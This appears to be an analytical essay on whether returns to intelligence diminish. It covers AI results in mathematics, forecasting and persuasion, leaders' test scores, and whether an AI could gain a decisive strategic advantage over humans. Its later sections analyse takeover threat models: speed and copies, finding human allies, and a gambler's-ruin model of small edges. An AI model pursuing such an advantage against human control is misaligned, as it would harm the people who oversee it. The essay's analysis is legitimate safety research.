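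In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) writes that he knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results. One is a faster algorithm for the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies. The algorithm's running time is proportional to $n(\log n)^{0.9999999999999}$ instead of $n\log n$. Ignoring constant factors, this would save about one part in three trillion of the running time on a billion data points.

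Aaronson argues that it's a mistake to judge mathematics this way. He thinks that if mathematicians understood the new ideas in all 372 papers, they could do many new things with them, some of practical value. This seems likely given the history of the subject, but the practical benefit would then depend on further work. Superhuman skill at proving theorems shows a large return to intelligence when the result is a theorem, but it doesn't show how large the return is in engineering or wealth.

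### A full score on a test

A score near 100% on a test doesn't show that a field has reached its ceiling. One example is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. When its hardest level, Tier 4, appeared in July 2025, the best AI score was about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem in it that no AI had yet solved, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI. Epoch declared the tier saturated.

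A model ten times as capable could gain at most another 2.4 percentage points on Tier 4. Epoch needs to know the right answers to mark the test, so a perfect score means knowing what the people who wrote the problems already knew. Scores rose rapidly and then almost stopped rising, but this doesn't show that further intelligence had stopped being useful, since the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came two months after the tier was saturated.

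Epoch also keeps a list of open problems. According to a comment on Understanding AI from about August 2026, AI had solved 3 of the 50, mostly less interesting ones. AI was therefore getting close to full marks on problems with known answers when it had solved very few open ones, and the big wave of results came afterwards.

Lists of open problems can run out too. The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of unsolved problems, which Thomas Bloom collected on a website. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, although mathematicians had solved some of them years earlier without anyone noticing. Bloom hoped that clearing away the easier problems would leave a core of hard ones that would show the limits of our knowledge.

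Even an empty list wouldn't mean that mathematics was finished, because anyone can write down another problem, such as the mathematician Terence Tao's (2026) example of finding the $10^{10^{10}}$th digit of pi. But most such problems are too easy or too hard to teach anyone anything, and Tao warns that good ones are becoming scarce as AI uses them up. If they run short, the next limit on progress may be how quickly people or machines can think of questions worth answering.

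## Forecasting, persuasion and leadership

Nobody knows how accurate an election forecast or how persuasive a speech could possibly be, so we have to estimate the ceiling in these fields. Narayanan and Kapoor think people are already close to it. In 2025 they predicted that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

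*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, objects that we can't tell how random the world is from our own limited understanding of it. One of its examples is predicting protein shapes, where human methods had levelled off at about 40% accuracy before the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%. The plateau was a limit of human methods. But most proteins fold the same way every time, so there was an answer to find, whereas an election two years away may depend on things that haven't happened yet.

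The reply also says that events were already proving both predictions false, but its evidence is weaker. It cites AI systems that forecast better than the median member of the public, and an experiment in which GPT-4 usually beat people in one-on-one debates. Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions are about trained people, and the people in those comparisons were mostly untrained.

### What a forecasting score can show

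Researchers usually grade forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while always saying 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose an event's chance is $q$, given everything a forecaster could know, and the forecaster says $p$. The expected score is

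$$q(1-q) + (p-q)^2$$

The first term is the irreducible error, and the second is the error added by misjudging the chance. Being off by 10 percentage points adds 0.01, and being off by 20 adds 0.04.

An average score gives only the sum of the two terms. A score of 0.081, for example, would be the best possible if every event had either a 9% or a 91% chance of happening, but it would leave a lot of room for improvement if a good enough forecaster could have known every answer in advance. We can test whether there is room for improvement by checking whether anyone does better on the same questions.

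The measured benefit of skill also depends on the choice of questions. The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the tournaments that identified "superforecasters", people who predict world events much better than most others year after year. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner advise forecasters to skip both "clocklike" questions, where a rule of thumb is nearly always right, and "cloudlike" ones, where nobody beats chance. Skill helps most on the questions in between, so a tournament made up of these will show a larger benefit from skill than a random sample of questions about the future would. But a question can stop being cloudlike, as next week's weather has since 1900.

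### AI against superforecasters

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters. In 2024, 39 superforecasters answered 200 of its questions. AI systems have kept answering new questions since then, and the institute adjusts the scores for difficulty.

In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* gave superforecasters a score of 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, a score of 0.101 (lower is better). The median public forecast had fallen from second place to 22nd in a year. The institute's later update, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, put the gap at 0.017. If superforecasters were perfect, that gap would mean that the best AI typically misjudged an event's probability by about 13 percentage points. The best AI score had improved by 0.015 in a year,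 and the institute projected that AI would catch up in November 2026, with a 95% range from January 2026 to November 2027.

By July 2026, several AI systems had probably caught up with superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from them. AI had drawn level in May on questions that the benchmark generates from data series such as share prices. Questions from prediction markets, where people bet on what will happen, need more judgement about one-off events. Superforecasters still led the nearest AI on these by 80.3 to 75.8 in April, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, but by July Cassi's system ranked above them.

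Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* mainly objects that the AI systems keep improving while the human scores all come from 2024. The objection is fair, though Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the result. The institute accepts that its comparison becomes less reliable over time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

Forecasters on the market questions also see the current market price. In an analysis on the EA Forum, Dominus (2026) found that 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench did worse than that price. None clearly did better after Dominus corrected for the number of tests, though the Cassi system and the superforecasters came closest. So on these questions, matching superforecasters may take little more than copying the market. Either market prices are close to the ceiling, or there are too few resolved questions to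 reveal a small advantage.

Tournaments on the forecasting site Metaculus suggest that AI was slightly further behind. In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* estimated that the best AI systems would score about 31 and top professionals 36, and that AI would catch up in about six months. A few top superforecasters said they were no longer confident of beating the AI systems.

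Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting therefore still held in the summer of 2026, but only narrowly. AI had improved at a fairly steady rate up to the human level. If people are near the ceiling, that improvement should soon slow down, but these results are too early to show whether it will.

### Room above the best forecasters

Daniel Reeves argues for a low ceiling, based on a 2010 study he co-authored. In it, prediction markets had smaller errors than simple statistical models, but only by 3% for sports results and 6% for film takings. If thousands of people betting money could improve so little on simple models, there may have been little left to predict.

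Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* replies that sports leagues try to make results unpredictable by using salary caps and drafts to keep teams evenly matched. Markets beat a constant 50% forecast by 0.04 Brier points in sports, while professionals beat it by 0.13 on Metaculus, where most questions are about geopolitics.

The essay's author, Scott Alexander, then estimates the ceiling by analogy. On his version of the Metaculus scale, GPT-4 scores 0, professional superforecasters score about 35 and a perfect forecaster would score about 100. The table's last column gives the average probability that the best possible AI would assign to events that happen, when skilled humans have put the market at 50%.

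| AI's lead over the best humans is like the lead of… | Ceiling | Average probability |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction markets over simple models | 56 | 54% |
| Samotsvety, a top forecasting team, over other superforecasters | 65 | 56% |
| Chess engines over grandmasters | 85 | 62% |

These figures are guesses, as Alexander says, and they depend on which analogy is right. But even the lowest, 54%, is more impressive than it sounds. A well-calibrated forecaster who was equally confident on every question would average 54% by picking the right side about 64% of the time. After a hundred independent bets at even odds, they would have a more than 99% chance of being ahead. To average 62%, they would have to pick the right side about three times in four. So even if the ceiling is only slightly above the best humans, reaching it first could be worth a lot, at least until the forecaster's bets moved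 the market.

### How a child's life will go

The Fragile Families Challenge tested whether better methods could predict what happens to individual families. Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported the results in 2020. They gave 160 teams data on 4,242 American families, with nearly 13,000 variables covering each child from birth to age nine. The teams predicted six outcomes at age 15, such as the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. They could see the outcomes for only half of the families.

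The researchers measured accuracy by $R^2$, which is 0 for a forecast that always gives the average and 1 for a perfect forecast. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. They were only slightly better than a simple formula with four variables. The teams used very different methods, but their predictions were closer to each other than to the actual outcomes.

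This looks like a ceiling, but only on predictions from these data. About 2,100 examples is very few for learning which of 13,000 variables matter, so a learner with a better prior might do better. To find out what the models had missed, Ian Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families for a 2024 paper. They attribute the errors partly to the difficulty of learning from limited data and partly to information the data didn't contain. Some important events happened after the last survey the teams could use. The surveys also left out some relevant facts and recorded others too crudely.

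Only the later events are unpredictable in any strong sense, and some of those may have had earlier signs. Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, criticise the usual division of errors into reducible and irreducible for a similar reason. An outcome that nobody can predict from one set of information may be predictable from another. A superhuman forecaster with the same survey answers might do little better than the four-variable formula, while an ordinary forecaster who could phone the family every month might do much better.

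### Persuasion by message and by conversation

Barak and Edelman doubt that intelligence helps much with persuasion, since adults struggle to talk a dog out of a bone or a child out of a toy. AI Impacts suggests another reason for a low ceiling on persuasion. Parts of the brain are chaotic on time scales of less than a second, so a superintelligence couldn't test its arguments on an exact simulation of someone.

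Two large experiments from 2025 measured what makes AI more persuasive. In the first, *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) asked 25,982 Americans for their views on a political issue. Some had first read a message of about 200 words, written by researchers or by one of 24 language models. A message from a model of average size moved opinion 5.8 percentage points towards its position.

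Increasing model size soon added little persuasiveness. Models with 7 to 13 billion parameters were about as persuasive as the best commercial models, which were probably at least twenty times as large. Based on the best-fitting curve, making the commercial models ten times larger was predicted to add less than one point. None of the models was significantly more persuasive than the human writers. Larger models may have done better mainly because they reliably wrote coherent messages on the right topic, which the best models already did perfectly.

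In the other experiment, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 issues. The table shows how much different changes added to the shift in opinion.

| Change | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Conversation instead of one 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| Newer version of GPT-4o, with different final training | 3.5 |
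| Picking the reply that a second model expects to persuade most (open models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times the computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Tailoring the argument to the person | 0.4 |

Model size still mattered in conversation, though each further point of persuasion takes several times as much computing power. Training and instructions added more. Tailoring messages to each person added very little, though people often fear it most. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), a smaller study, found no clear benefit from either tailoring or interaction. But the conversation experiment is much larger and gives good reason to think that interaction helps.

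The gain from picking the best reply is a partial answer to AI Impacts, because people can be too chaotic to simulate exactly and still respond predictably on average. The second model had learned from about 56,000 conversations which replies tend to change people's minds. It chose from at least 12 possible replies each time, without simulating anyone's brain.

In the conversation experiment, the best combination of methods had an estimated maximum shift of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who disagreed at first. These estimates cover only the methods tested, so they aren't a ceiling on persuasion in general. Accuracy was also lower with this combination, as about 30% of the factual claims in those conversations were wrong, compared with 16% on average.

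### AI against champion debaters

By 2026 AI could out-persuade trained people as well. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several groups of human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

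| Persuader | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion contest | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching consisted of eight hours with a tool that let the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. Their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. No human persuader had a higher estimated effect than the AI.

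The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write about as slowly and briefly as a debater, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and it only tied with the coached debaters. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, better than the number of accurate claims did.

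This gives some support to Narayanan and Kapoor, who accept that people are slow. With the same number of words, the best debaters may be about as persuasive as today's AI. But a debater can't type 300 words in a second, so the AI still wins in a real contest.

The reader's time also sets a limit. The AI wrote about 1,900 words per conversation, over about six and a half replies, and these take about eight minutes to read. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, so the reader would not have had time to read three times as much.

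*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) also found that AI was more persuasive than professional campaigning. Conversations with AI raised support for an immigration policy by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. The video lasted a minute at most, so part of the difference may come from the conversations being longer. Asking the models to use facts and evidence didn't always make them more persuasive, and it made GPT-4.1 considerably less so.

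Most of the persuasive effect fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect. An AI would probably have to keep talking to people to maintain its influence.

None of this properly tests persuasion against self-interest. In one experiment, the AI got people to give Save the Children 21 pence more of a £1 bonus than a control group did, while professional fundraisers got 7 pence more. But Narayanan and Kapoor had already dismissed a similar test with a £20 bonus, because people often give to charity anyway. A commenter on their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, suggests that real cases may be harder because people whose goals are under threat work out what is happening and change how they respond.

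Making a model larger now does little to make a single message more persuasive. In conversation, AI has kept getting more persuasive and has surpassed the best people tested, but nobody knows how much more it can improve. There is too little evidence to say how good AI could become at persuading people to harm themselves or give up something important.

### Swedish leaders' test scores

Barak and Edelman's evidence on leadership comes from a study by Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues, which used an intelligence test that the Swedish army gave to young men. Scores ranged from 1 to 9, with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of about two points.

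| Occupation | Average score | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Heads of firms with 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 675 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 679 |
| Heads of firms with 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 1,046 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 802 |
| Heads of firms with 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 1,926 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 568 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 530 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 640 |

Barak and Edelman point out that leaders, who have to plan further ahead, score lower than doctors and economists but earn more. They take this as support for their view of long-range planning. In the same table, the heads of larger firms have higher scores, which suggests that intelligence is still useful to a leader.

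An occupation's average score mostly reflects how people get into it. Medical schools select students by grades, which depend heavily on the abilities this test measures. Companies look for many other qualities in a leader. AI Impacts notes that a trade-off between intelligence and something like charisma would explain the scores equally well.

Selection for other traits can produce scores like these even if the returns to intelligence never diminish. For example, a board might pick the best man in every thousand by adding up several independent, equally weighted traits, including intelligence.

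| Number of traits | Average intelligence of those chosen |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4 standard deviations above average |
| 4 | 1.7 |
| 16 | 0.84 |

The real heads of large firms are about 0.85 standard deviations above average in intelligence. In this example, each extra point of intelligence adds the same amount to a leader's total, so the low average doesn't show whether returns diminish.

Another Swedish study supports this explanation. *Are CEOs Born Leaders?* (2018), by Renée Adams, Matti Keloharju and Samuli Knüpfer, used army test results for more than a million men. It found that heads of large companies were about as intelligent as doctors, but army psychologists had rated them about half a standard deviation higher on qualities such as emotional stability. The study defined a large company differently from Dal Bó, which apparently removed most of the gap in intelligence.

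But if many traits matter, being extremely good at one of them may not be enough. In the example with 16 traits, the chosen leaders' totals average about 13.5 standard deviations, so a machine that was average at everything else would need to be that far above average in intelligence to match them. This gives Barak and Edelman some support, unless intelligence can replace the other traits. It probably can to some extent, since people in the donation experiment rated the AI as more empathetic than the professional fundraisers.

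### The top of the ability range

Studies of the most able people test more directly whether returns to intelligence run out. Marc Keuschnigg, Arnout van de Rijt and Thijs Bol (2023) compared the wages of about 59,000 Swedish men with their scores on an army cognitive test. Average scores rose with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than those just below them.

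This shows that the highest earners aren't the most intelligent people, but not that extra intelligence stops raising income. If a few people get very rich through luck or family connections, average ability will level off among top earners even if every extra point of ability raises pay by the same amount. The plateau may also be specific to Sweden. Bernt Bratsberg, Ole Rogeberg and Marko Terviö looked for it in Norway and Finland and found that the relationship between ability and income was steeper at the top.

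Studies that start from ability instead of income mostly find that outcomes keep improving as ability rises. Matt Brown, Jonathan Wai and Christopher Chabris (2021) followed 48,558 people in Britain and the United States and found almost no sign that the benefits of ability level off or reverse. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth followed children who scored in the top 1% in mathematics by about age 13. As adults, the top quarter of this group had earned more doctorates, published more scientific work and registered more patents than the bottom quarter.

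There is some evidence that leadership peaks below the highest levels of intelligence. John Antonakis, Robert House and Dean Keith Simonton (2017) studied 379 middle managers and found that colleagues rated their leadership highest at an IQ of about 120, though such ratings don't measure results. One explanation is that people find it hard to follow someone who thinks very differently from them. A machine might avoid this by explaining its plans more simply.

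All these studies cover a narrow range of ability. Even a person whose ability is one in ten thousand is less than four standard deviations above average, and the Swedish army's test gives about 4% of men the same top score, so it doesn't distinguish among them. Within that range, achievement mostly keeps rising with ability, but the data can't show whether it would keep rising for a leader far more intelligent than any human.

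## Whether better planning gives a decisive advantage

A leader far more intelligent than any human would still face rivals with powerful AI tools of their own. This is the central point of Barak and Edelman's 2022 essay. They accept that future AI will process information far better than people do, but ask how much that helps against people who can use AI too.

### The engineer and the chief executive

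Barak and Edelman sort goals by when someone can judge the result. Designing a bridge is a short-term goal, even if the bridge has to stand for a century, because engineers can test the design before anyone builds it. Maximizing a company's value over ten years is a long-term goal, because nobody can be confident in the strategy until the company has followed it.

Barak and Edelman then imagine two firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other is entirely AI. Both have equally good engineers, so the all-AI firm can win only if its chief executive makes better decisions. Those decisions depend on events years away, and beyond some horizon they expect even the most sophisticated forecaster to do no better than a simple rule of thumb. An AI chief executive would therefore be only slightly better than a human one, if at all, even though an AI engineer would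 be far better than an unaided human engineer.

The human chief executive can also take strategic advice from AI, as long as the adviser can explain it. A person can check advice such as "Sell this product at a loss to gain market share" against the sales figures. An AI chief executive could follow a strategy with no short explanation, like a chess engine that gives up its queen because it has an answer to every possible reply. The board would have to trust such a strategy for years without understanding it. Barak and Edelman doubt that strategies like this work at all in a world with so much chance and so many unpredictable people. They also point out that checking an idea is usually easier than finding it. For example, undergraduates learn quantum mechanics, which took thousands of years to discover.

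A footnote to their essay gives an example that is awkward for their argument. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a person and a chess engine consistently beat engines playing alone. No major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since AlphaZero, presumably because the human would no longer contribute anything. Human chief executives could also become unnecessary, unless business really is much less predictable than chess.

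AI Impacts accepts that returns to intelligence fall as the future gets harder to predict, but doesn't accept that the best possible long-range decisions take less skill. Finding good rules of thumb and knowing when to use them is difficult, so human leaders may fall well short of the best possible decisions even where detailed forecasts are useless. People are also bad at many things that aren't inherently unpredictable. AI Impacts therefore thinks unpredictability reduces a superintelligence's advantage over people without eliminating it, and doubts that people with narrow AI tools could compete with one. This criticism seems right, though AI Impacts doesn't measure the advantage either.

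One reader of the essay objected that Barak and Edelman would have to rule out every possible brilliant strategy, because an AI needs only one. But the AI also has to know which strategy is brilliant before trying it.

### What has changed since 2022

Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for success, had achieved little outside games when Barak and Edelman wrote. They gave a reason to expect this to continue. If each step of a task has a 10% chance of leading to a dead end, a system completes a 10-step task 35% of the time but a 100-step task only about once in 38,000 attempts, so on the longer task it would almost never earn a reward to learn from.

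The arithmetic is right, but the result depends as much on the error rate as on the length of the task. With a 1% chance of a dead end at each step, the system completes the 100-step task 37% of the time. Reinforcement learning has since driven much of AI's progress in coding and mathematics, where computers can check the answers, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

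METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures this progress with a *time horizon*, the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that a model completes half the time. The best models' time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Newsroom America describes METR's original plot as showing the horizon doubling about every four months. At that rate, it would grow from one hour to 2,000 hours, a working year, in about 44 months, by late 2028. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities are still improving exponentially.

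The doubling time is more reliable than the time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data with less certain estimates of how long people take on the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but the horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. Equal multiples of the horizon also don't mean equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute ones was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

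Real work is harder than METR's tasks, which *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes as self-contained and well specified, like a job for a new employee who doesn't know the project. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) found that the task lengths extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times longer than those AI completes 80% of the time inside OpenAI, and 41 times longer than those inside Google. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, a constant 33-fold gap would delay each milestone by only about 20 months, but Naam finds that the gap is growing. When Epoch AI gave six leading models some of its own staff's work, none met the standard it expects of an employee (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

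Judgement has improved more slowly than coding. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But the newest models' test designs are "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

Barak and Edelman were therefore right that AI would advance fastest on work that someone can grade, but they underestimated how long those tasks could become. Neither result tests their claim about chief executives. Even a very long programming task is short-term in their sense if a computer can check the result. Weak judgement in today's models shows that good judgement is hard to train, but it doesn't show that good judgement would be of little use.

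They also expected limits on computing power to slow how fast AI could improve itself. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they were before October 2025, probably mostly because of AI's contribution. METR saw no strong diminishing returns so far. Outsiders can't check much of this because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence METR found most informative, which Anthropic removed.

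Barak joined OpenAI in 2024 and has kept part of the 2022 view. In his 2025 essay *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, he wrote that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence, meaning one that doesn't share human aims.

### A lead that nobody can stop

The opposing case starts with Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage". Whether anyone gains one depends partly on how fast AI improves. Suppose the nearest rival is three months behind. If AI goes from human level to far beyond it in a week, the leader can finish before the rival has begun. If the same progress takes ten years, the lead means little, because the rival has almost the same technology throughout.

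Bostrom lists six abilities that could give an AI power: improving itself, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, inventing technology and earning money. Barak and Edelman answer that the last three are engineering and scientific work, which people could give to AI tools. Their answer holds only if those tools are about as good as the rival's. If one AI is a week of very rapid progress ahead of all the others, the defenders' engineering no longer matches its own, and the two-firm thought experiment doesn't apply.

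Even a very large technological lead may not be decisive. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and it still failed to get its way on many issues, including the future of eastern Europe.

In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, written to accompany their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that strong superiority on only one or two dimensions may be enough for an AI. Their example is the Spanish conquistadors, who had the same kind of brains as the people they conquered but better technology.

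The example is good evidence that a lead in a few areas can be decisive, but the conquistadors also had other advantages. When Hernán Cortés took the Aztec capital in 1521, he had about a thousand Spaniards and tens of thousands of local allies, and smallpox had already killed many of the defenders. The Aztecs' neighbours could have joined them against the Spaniards, but they mostly sided with the Spaniards instead. An AI that offered people something they wanted might find allies in the same way.

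Yudkowsky and Soares also say that small advantages can compound extremely quickly. The speed depends on how often each side reinvests. Suppose one side's resources grow 1% more than its rival's with each round of reinvestment. If the rival starts nine times as large, that side will overtake it after 221 rounds. That takes 221 years if a round lasts a year, but about seven months if it lasts a day.

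Yudkowsky, Soares and others at MIRI also expect AI to pass through the human range quickly. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) note that Go programs took about a year to go from never beating even the weakest professionals to never losing to the best. However, Go has clear rules and programs can practise against themselves, and AI has improved much more gradually at forecasting.

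Paul Christiano, head of the Alignment Research Center, thinks that on the current path there is a one in three chance that a superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). This is one expert's judgement, but it shows that some well-informed people are far from thinking that humans are near the ceiling of useful intelligence.

### Speed and copies

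Suppose there is a ceiling on the quality of decisions, and the best human managers have reached it. A machine that decides equally well but much faster could still beat them, and so could a thousand copies of it. Bostrom distinguishes superintelligence that comes from speed, from numbers and from quality, and this ceiling would limit only the third kind.

Yudkowsky and Soares estimate how fast a machine could think. Transistors switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times a second. Even if imitating one nerve signal took a thousand switches in a row, the machine would think 10,000 times as fast as a person and do a year's thinking in 53 minutes. They offer this to illustrate what physics allows, not to predict the speed of any particular system.

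Unpredictability can make speed more valuable. If the errors in a plan double every day, they grow 128-fold between weekly reviews but only 3% between hourly ones. So chaos makes a ten-year plan useless, but it gives an advantage to whoever can correct a short plan more often.

People with AI tools get much of this speed too, except in the parts of the work they keep for themselves. If people do a fraction $h$ of the work and AI does the rest $s$ times as fast as before, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

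$$\frac{1}{h + (1-h)/s}$$

With $h = 0.1$ and $s = 10{,}000$, the factor is just under 10, and better tools could not raise it above 10. An all-AI firm would be 10,000 times as fast. The human-led firm could catch up by having its people approve less, but this would reduce their control.

Slow experiments narrow the gap. If another tenth of the work consists of waiting for cells to grow, the human-led firm speeds up fivefold and the all-AI firm tenfold. The all-AI firm is then only twice as fast as its rival, far less than a thousand times as fast. A twofold lead could still decide a race for one patent.

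Copies help most when a task needs many separate attempts. If one attempt has a 1% chance of success, a hundred independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. Copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so the real figure would be lower. Each copy also needs computer chips, so this advantage goes to whoever controls the most computing power, which may be the humans.

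### Grace's doubts and the replies

Katja Grace, a founder of AI Impacts, set out the doubts about a decisive advantage in 2022, in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, such as human extinction.)

Some of these doubts concern how much room there is to do tasks better. Grace guesses that there is a lot overall, but thinks this isn't obvious and varies by task. Forks, for example, may already be 95% as good as forks can be, so even a brilliant designer couldn't make one twice as useful. In a contest, though, AI may have plenty of room to beat people even when its extra skill creates no more value. If an incredible AI prosecutor faces an incredible AI defence lawyer, neither gains anything from being incredible, but a human lawyer would lose to either of them.

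One reader replied that AI doesn't need much headroom to be disruptive, because a system only slightly better at business could drive out most competitors almost at once. That is true if all customers switch to the best seller, but in many markets the second-best seller can stay in business.

Grace also doubts that individual intelligence is the source of human power. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average person today can order drinks from across the world. The difference comes from knowledge that people have shared and built up over generations. Grace therefore thinks a somewhat superhuman AI would contribute to a large project but not replace it. The Manhattan Project had John von Neumann, one of the most brilliant mathematicians of the century, and still took a hundred thousand people several years.

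This argument is strong against one slightly superhuman machine taking over the world, but much weaker against many machines, since a hundred thousand copies could staff a project the size of the Manhattan Project. Grace accepts that the total amount of thinking AI does for its own ends is what matters, and that AI is probably better than people at absorbing information and working together. It is still unclear whether people would give AI systems the money, legal rights and positions that let a person use society's knowledge.

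Grace sees three advantages for an AI that pursues its own goals over humans with good tools. Humans may have no equivalent tool, every part of the AI's work can take the final goal into account, and using its own abilities is smoother than picking up a tool. This last advantage matters mostly for quick, small jobs. Multiplying in your head may help you buy cheaper groceries, for example, but it matters less when you buy a house, because you have time to find a calculator. A commenter replied that if AI is better than people, two AIs working together should be better than a person and an AI, because the person slows the AI down.

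Employers also have reason not to trust an AI whose aims they can't check, so they may prefer a slightly less capable human. This preference protects people only as long as AI systems need human employers, because systems that could run their own companies would mainly have to trust each other.

### When a small edge wins everything

According to the ceiling argument, a small gain in planning isn't decisive. A simple model shows when it would be. Two parties hold 100 units of resources between them. In each round the winner takes one unit from the loser, and they continue until one party has everything.

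Let $P_i$ be a party's chance of winning everything when it holds $i$ units, and let $p$ be its chance of winning each round, with $q = 1-p$. After one round it has either $i+1$ or $i-1$ units, so

$$P_i = p\,P_{i+1} + q\,P_{i-1}$$

It follows that each extra unit adds $q/p$ times as much to the chance of winning as the unit before it. Adding these up from $P_0 = 0$ to $P_{100} = 1$ gives

$$P_i = \frac{1-(q/p)^i}{1-(q/p)^{100}}$$

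At even odds, the chance is $i/100$. The table shows the results for a party that starts with 10 units against a rival's 90.

| Rounds won | Chance of winning everything | Average number of rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 900 |
| 51% | 34% | 1,180 |
| 55% | 87% | 770 |
| 60% | 98% | 440 |

In chess, an expected score of 51% corresponds to a lead of about 7 Elo points, and 55% to about 35. Few spectators would notice either difference in a single game, but over hundreds of rounds either can outweigh starting with a ninth of the opponent's resources.

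If the better party has a 55% chance of winning each round, its rival's size hardly matters. Against 990 units instead of 90, the better party still wins everything 87% of the time, though it takes about 8,600 rounds. The better party's own reserve matters much more. If it starts with one unit instead of ten, its chance of winning everything falls to 18%, because a short run of bad luck ruins it before its skill can make a difference. An AI that starts with almost no resources is in this position.

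### What weakens the edge

The model assumes many small, independent rounds between two parties that never change. Here is what happens to the party with 10 units and a 55% edge when one of these assumptions fails.

| Change to the contest | Chance of winning everything |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Its strategy wins either 45% or 65% of all rounds, and nobody knows which | 50% |
| The rival has a 1 in 1,000 chance each round of ending the contest | 38% |
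| Each round is for 10 units | 21% |
| The rival copies its methods after 100 rounds, making the odds even | 20% |
| Rivals join forces and cut its share of rounds to 49% | 1% |
| The rival has a 1 in 100 chance each round of ending the contest | 0.1% |

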